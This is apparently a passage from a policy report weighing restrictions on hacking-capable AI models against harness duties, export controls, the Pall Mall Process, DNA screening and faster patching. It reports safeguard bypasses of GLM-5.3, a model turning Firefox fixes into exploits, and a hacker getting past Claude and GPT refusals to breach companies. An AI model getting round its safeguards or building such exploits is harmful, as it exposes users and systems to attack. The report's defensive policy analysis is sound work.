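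The elicitation gap is a reason for a developer to restrict a model even when its test results look acceptable, and further training can widen the gap. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to later training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on later training. Kimi K3's July scores did not show that further training could bring its weights level with Mythos 5 within months. Both improvements came from the original developers, who had large amounts of compute, so neither shows that a criminal group could do the same with downloaded weights.

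The risk from a mistake is also greater with published weights, because nobody can recall them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3. The safeguards in these models did little even before anyone removed them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

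The measurements support these two arguments more firmly than they support the claim that a delay of a few months makes people safer. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. For any one flaw,

time to spare = gap − (time to find + time to fix + time to install).

Suppose the gap is 150 days. If a browser maker finds a flaw after 30 days, fixes it in 14 and gets the update to most users in another 14, those users are safe from it 92 days before attackers get a similar model. But makers of industrial control software took an average of 150 days to produce a fix, according to a figure Smeets cites. Even if they found the flaw on the first day, the gap would be over before anyone could install the fix. A restriction of this length therefore helps most where updates are already fast, and may do little for power stations and factories.

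Publishing a fix can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment for Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 received security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built attacks against six recent releases of Firefox, using about $1,000 of compute. Someone who opened a malicious web page could have lost files and saved passwords without clicking on anything. Defenders who use a restricted model to find thousands of flaws will publish many such fixes. Projects that publish fixes before sending them to users would have to shorten that delay to benefit fully from a head start.

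The June directive did not last long enough to help much in this way. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, while the quick browser maker in the example needs 58 days to find a flaw, fix it and distribute the fix. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing partners, who were supposed to be finding the flaws, for two weeks or more.

### Attackers who have other options

The value of a restriction depends on the fraction of attackers it keeps out and on how much worse they do with the next-best model. In the July tests, the best American models completed The Last Ones in about 65% of attempts and Kimi K3 in 10%. A restriction that kept nine in ten attackers from using the American models would therefore have reduced average success by about 50 percentage points. On ExploitBench, the reduction in success at running code of the attacker's choice would have been about 44 points. The tests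 were run against simulated or isolated targets with the American models' outer safeguards switched off, but they show that a restriction could have mattered a great deal in July. By November, the difference had fallen close to zero on AISI's newer ranges for a model at the level of Mythos 5.

Nobody has measured what fraction of attackers restrictions keep out, so nine in ten is only an assumption. Fable and Mythos were absent from the hacking cases that Anthropic reported in September, which suggests that its restrictions keep out many attackers. However, a developer can count only the misuse it detects.

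Many attackers do not need the strongest models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of doubtful skill who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer the best models. In many cases the hacker gave only vague instructions and let the model find the weak points and write the code. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten requests as violations, and the hacker got past those refusals too. Uren argues that a model on the hacker's own computer could now do the same work, and that governments should concentrate on making systems harder to attack.

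For ordinary targets like these, the evidence supports Uren. Restricting Mythos 5 would not have protected those 14 companies. But Uren goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and the Kimi K3 results don't support that for well-defended targets. In July, an attacker could not rely on the best open-weight model to turn a known browser flaw into full control.

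Uren also imagines a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The models that now come close to it in capability are far too big for that. Kimi K3 would need about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold its 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each, or about ten at half a byte. A serious criminal group can rent such chips, but the cloud company then has a record of the customer.

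Using a copy of a model that someone else hosts is cheap. AISI calculates that a 100-million-token attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help if failures are random, but much less if the model always gets stuck at the same step. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far into the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

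The foreign military intelligence services that the American government named as attackers in June are among the groups best able to do without an American model. They can build their own harnesses, and AgentFlow found its ten Chrome flaws with an open-weight model. But harnesses have helped weaker models much less with building exploits, so the evidence that capable attackers can do without an American model is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

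### What defenders lose

Restrictions also keep models from people who would use them to protect others. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the June directive. Allied countries lost tools they had been using for defence. Some European lawmakers called America's power to switch off a model a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

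Safeguards can have the same effect on a smaller scale. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping. Investigators have to examine malicious code and retrace an attacker's steps, and a classifier may not distinguish this work from an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. The case gives some support to Z.ai's claim that open-weight models help defenders. But a developer could also help them without publishing its weights. Because victims need access within hours, it would have to approve trusted organisations before they are attacked, and give them a version with fewer safeguards.

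## Rules for harnesses, attack tools and materials

Approving trusted defenders in advance works because a developer can find out who they are. A model usually has no information about who is using it or why. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument on that limitation in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email, for example, can mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, just like any other work email. The harm is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing emails at all.

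Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. For most other misuse, they want the main defences to be where the attacker uses the output. Email filters and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses. A developer has a reason not to look very hard, because building the strongest possible attack harness around its own model may show that it is selling a dangerous product it can't fix.

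The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 supports the point about context, because each task that Claude received looked harmless on its own. But Anthropic caught the attackers by monitoring what their accounts did. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected such monitoring to be easier than building refusals into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together. They would require anyone who hosts a model to do it. So even a defence outside the model may depend on the company that runs the model.

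*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, apply the argument to policy. The later essay compares nonproliferation, which tries to keep a capability from spreading, with resilience, which reduces the harm when it does spread. Nuclear nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck, so a government that wanted to stop the spread of capable models would have to license new releases and restrict open-weight models. It instead favors paying people who report flaws, speeding up patching, and giving schools, hospitals and power companies the AI-assisted testing that technology companies already have.

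Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is the fuzzer. Fuzzers have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download one. Defenders gained a great deal from them because they had better access to their own systems. The precedent is less reassuring for Mythos Preview, because a fuzzer only makes a program crash, whereas Mythos Preview could often build the exploit too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting such models might help for a short time, so their dispute with supporters of restriction is largely about where governments should focus.

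### Few model developers, many harness makers

Even if safety depends on the whole setting in which a model is used, the model may still be the best place to intervene. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) argues briefly that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements don't help anyone decide which belong where.

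The best reason to regulate the model is that far fewer firms build frontier models than adapt them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms that build frontier systems at five to ten. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that thousands of people and companies adapt those firms' models, through further training or by building a harness. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service to adapt OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Nobody has to register a harness, so the number of harness makers is unknown.

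The number matters because an attacker needs only one source. If n parties hold something that anyone can copy, and each independently keeps it from attackers with probability c, the chance that it never gets out is

P = cⁿ.

Ten developers that are each 95% reliable would all succeed about 60% of the time. A hundred makers of attack tools would all succeed about 37% of the time, even if each were 99% reliable. With a thousand makers, the chance would be less than one in ten thousand.

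Models lose this advantage when their developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot AI and Z.ai do. Both companies are in China, where American rules for developers don't bind them. The argument from small numbers therefore works only for the newest closed models, and only for the months until somebody releases the weights of an equally capable model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the small number of firms is a reason to regulate the firm instead of the model. They accept that a system's abilities increasingly come from its harness and the computing power that runs it. A firm's duties could cover both, along with matters not tied to any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms and watching for sabotage by insiders. Those duties would extend to some of the most widely used harnesses, because big developers such as Anthropic (Claude Code) and OpenAI (Codex) make them, but would not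 extend to a free tool like ARTEX.

Williams and colleagues would also first require the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. They would impose direct duties on harness makers only where someone could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Neither group can manage the risk alone, because a developer can't foresee every harness and a harness maker may know too little about the model to recognise a danger. Early in 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from a modified model. The espionage campaign is a clear later case, because they count adding a harness as a modification.

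There is also a theoretical reason not to leave safety to the companies that adapt models. Fast Company Middle East describes a mathematical model by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author, in which a developer and a company that adapts its product each decide how much to spend on safety. In their model, weak rules for the adapting company alone can backfire, perhaps because the developer spends less when it expects the other company to handle safety. The model does not represent any existing law, so it shows that this could happen but not how likely it is.

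### A duty for whoever builds the harness

Riegler and colleagues' harness found nine planted flaws with almost no help from the model inside it. They would keep restrictions on models and also require whoever assembles a harness to assess what the whole system can do, because that person controls the design and is best placed to foresee the result.

European law already uses this principle elsewhere. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of its provider, and the original provider must supply documentation and access for testing. Similarly, under the EU's revised product liability rules, a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer.

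A harness builder fits poorly into the AI Act's roles of provider, deployer, importer and distributor. A provider's duties begin when it puts a system on the market or into service, but a research team may only use its harness internally. The rule on modifications applies to high-risk systems already on the market, whereas the builder usually starts with a general-purpose model. The builder does not count as the provider of that model either, since a harness uses no training compute. Companies that build products on such models have some duties, but these are fairly light and mostly concern information rather than testing how well the product can hack.

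Riegler and colleagues claim that lawmakers did not write these rules with the builder in mind, but don't rule out that someone could stretch them to cover the builder. Another problem is that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, comes closer. Under Article 13(5), a manufacturer that uses other people's components in a product, including free and open-source ones, must check them with due care and remains responsible for the security of the whole product. That is nearly the duty Riegler and colleagues want, with a model as the component. But the act requires products to be secure against attack and doesn't address their ability to attack other systems, so a carefully written attack harness could comply. It also applies mainly to commercial products,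 and many harnesses are free.

Any such duty depends on measuring the right thing. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attempts to get around the safeguards of each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude and 61% of those on GPT-4o as successes. A person who read the supposed successes found usable harmful content in none of the attempts on Claude and 46% of those on GPT-4o. A buyer who relied on the AI judge and rejected every model with a failure rate above 30% would have rejected both and missed the difference. Only one person checked the results, but three automated graders using a published, more lenient standard also found a large gap between the models.

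Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have drafted a severity scale with a similar purpose. It rates a bypass of a model's safeguards from 0 to 4, with 0 meaning that a public tool in an equivalent harness could do the same thing in reasonable time without extra expertise. Such a scale would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much the reported bypass added to what attackers could already do.

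The assessment duty would apply to evaluators, security teams and buyers, who produce or rely on figures about what a system can do. A government deciding whether to restrict a model could then see how much of a test result came from the harness. The duty would not stop criminals, and Riegler and colleagues still want restrictions on models to deal with people who would ignore it.

A broader rule could require an assessment before anyone publishes a harness. Acting after publication is often too late. ARTEX, for example, kept turning up on new machines after GitHub had removed it. A security company has the resources to test a harness before release, but a student sharing a small project may not, and an attacker can avoid the requirement by publishing anonymously.

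*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) suggests another way to handle dangerous harnesses. Defenders would build the best attacking agents they can, confine them to audited cyber ranges, and use what they learn to make agents that only defend. Audits might prevent a leak like the one that released EternalBlue. Making agents that only defend is harder, because an agent that is good at finding flaws in order to fix them has much of what an attacker needs.

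### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments have tried to control attack tools for much longer than AI harnesses. In December 2013 the roughly forty countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and related technology, agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software". This is software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, in order to take data or change how a program runs. A major concern was companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

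The members tried to spare researchers by controlling the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, rather than the software itself. But they also controlled the technology for developing it, which could include an explanation of how to exploit a flaw. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, researchers and companies objected that people might need an export licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker. The department dropped the proposal, and the United States reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange when they report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

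There is little evidence that export controls on hacking tools have had any effect, and most of it concerns single firms. In 2016, for example, Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, which had sold spyware to many governments. Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement decides for itself which exports to allow. Israel, home to several leading spyware firms, is not a member, though it has its own export controls. In March 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, which is meant to clarify how such controls apply to commercial hacking tools.

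Applying the same controls to AI harnesses would repeat the 2015 dispute, because attackers and professional testers use the same software. It would also leave out many harnesses, since Wassenaar controls generally exempt software that is already public.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began a separate effort at a London conference in February 2024. Its founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", meaning hacking tools and services that companies sell. The declaration accepts that these have legitimate uses, so it aims for responsible behaviour rather than a ban.

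A voluntary code of practice for governments followed in April 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* points out that the code neither prohibits governments from buying high-risk spyware nor requires them to tell a software maker when they buy or exploit a zero-day. The center also fears that the code's wording on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing, as researchers feared under Wassenaar.

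On 11 November 2026 fourteen governments adopted guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance commercial hacking tools, as Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Under the guidelines, these companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards, monitor abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines are not binding and carry no penalties, so any pressure has to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the United States backed the guidelines, but human rights groups say they fall short.

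It is too early to judge the company guidelines, but the code for governments seems to have changed little. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites a study by Ukraine's parliament and the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, which found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handles such tools. Spyware companies still had a presence or technical infrastructure in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. This is a weak test of the code, which doesn't ban the industry and had been in place for little more than a year.

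The structure of the market is a better reason for doubt. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, linked 435 entities in 42 countries to the spyware trade (Messieh, 2024, *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*). Its later study of brokers and resellers, *Mythical Beasts* (2026), identifies their secrecy as a gap in current policy. Investigators still can't say how Coruna passed between its users, and a government can hardly enforce a promise about sales it doesn't know about.

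### Screening DNA orders

Making a virus from its genetic sequence requires physical pieces of DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did not face this barrier because the organisers supplied the materials.

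In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, shortly after the requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for a similar condition on federal research funding. Both versions apply to publicly funded buyers, so a private customer could still look for a company that doesn't screen. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan still list better screening among the things governments should do.

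Voluntary screening has failed in at least one test. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 companies they ordered from had supplied fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Making a working virus from the fragments would have taken considerable skill. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

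These tests measure how often screening fails, but not how many attacks it prevents, because attempts are too rare to count. One careless company may be enough for an attacker, just as one careless toolmaker is enough for a hacker. But the attacker has to find that company, and ordering from a careful one may leave a record with a name and address. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory could remove the need to order from a company, unless their makers build in screening.

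### Comparing the options

| Option | Who must comply | Can others see a breach? | Can anyone reverse a release? | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rules | Five to ten American firms and a few abroad | Often for large training runs, less often for theft | Yes for hosted models, no for published or stolen weights | Low for testing duties, high when users lose access |
| Harness duties | Probably thousands of builders, many unknown | Rarely | No, once others have copies | Low for large firms, high for hobbyists and small teams |
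| Tool controls | Hundreds of firms and brokers in dozens of countries | Rarely before an attack | No, but a fix makes an exploit useless on updated devices | Licences and legal doubt for security researchers |
| DNA-order screening | Companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it | Yes, through test orders | No, but companies can refuse the next order | Identity checks and some delays |
| Faster patching | Software makers and everyone who runs their software | Often, by scanning for old versions | No need, since a fix also works against tools already in use | Staff time and occasional faulty updates |

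Patching still helps a lot when some owners don't comply. If 90% of owners install a fix, 90% of devices are safe from that flaw. A control that 90% of toolmakers obey may stop hardly anyone from getting the tool, because attackers can turn to the other 10%. Patching also works even if defenders don't know who the attackers are or which model they use.

Its weakness is the systems that nobody looks after. Zhuo and colleagues argue that the cost of skilled labour used to protect obscure targets, because attackers could not afford to tailor an attack to each one. An attack is profitable on average when

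chance of success × gain > cost of an attempt.

If an agent's attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $2,000, the attacker profits when more than one attempt in 200 succeeds. Attacks on many neglected servers could succeed that often, and some of these servers run software that no longer gets fixes.

Rules on models can give defenders time to reach more of these systems. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". Copying a capability gets cheaper every year, so a restriction can delay its spread but not prevent it. Toner therefore supports short delays, provided governments use them to strengthen defences, including DNA screening.

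Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer. If power companies learn two months before a model's release that it will be able to build exploits, they gain as much time as two more months of restriction would give them, at least for work that doesn't require the model itself. Toner wrote that a capability often takes only a couple of years to go from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop. The best open-weight models need far more than a laptop, but at hacking they have recently caught up with closed ones within months. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old equipment would have to start before the dangerous model exists.
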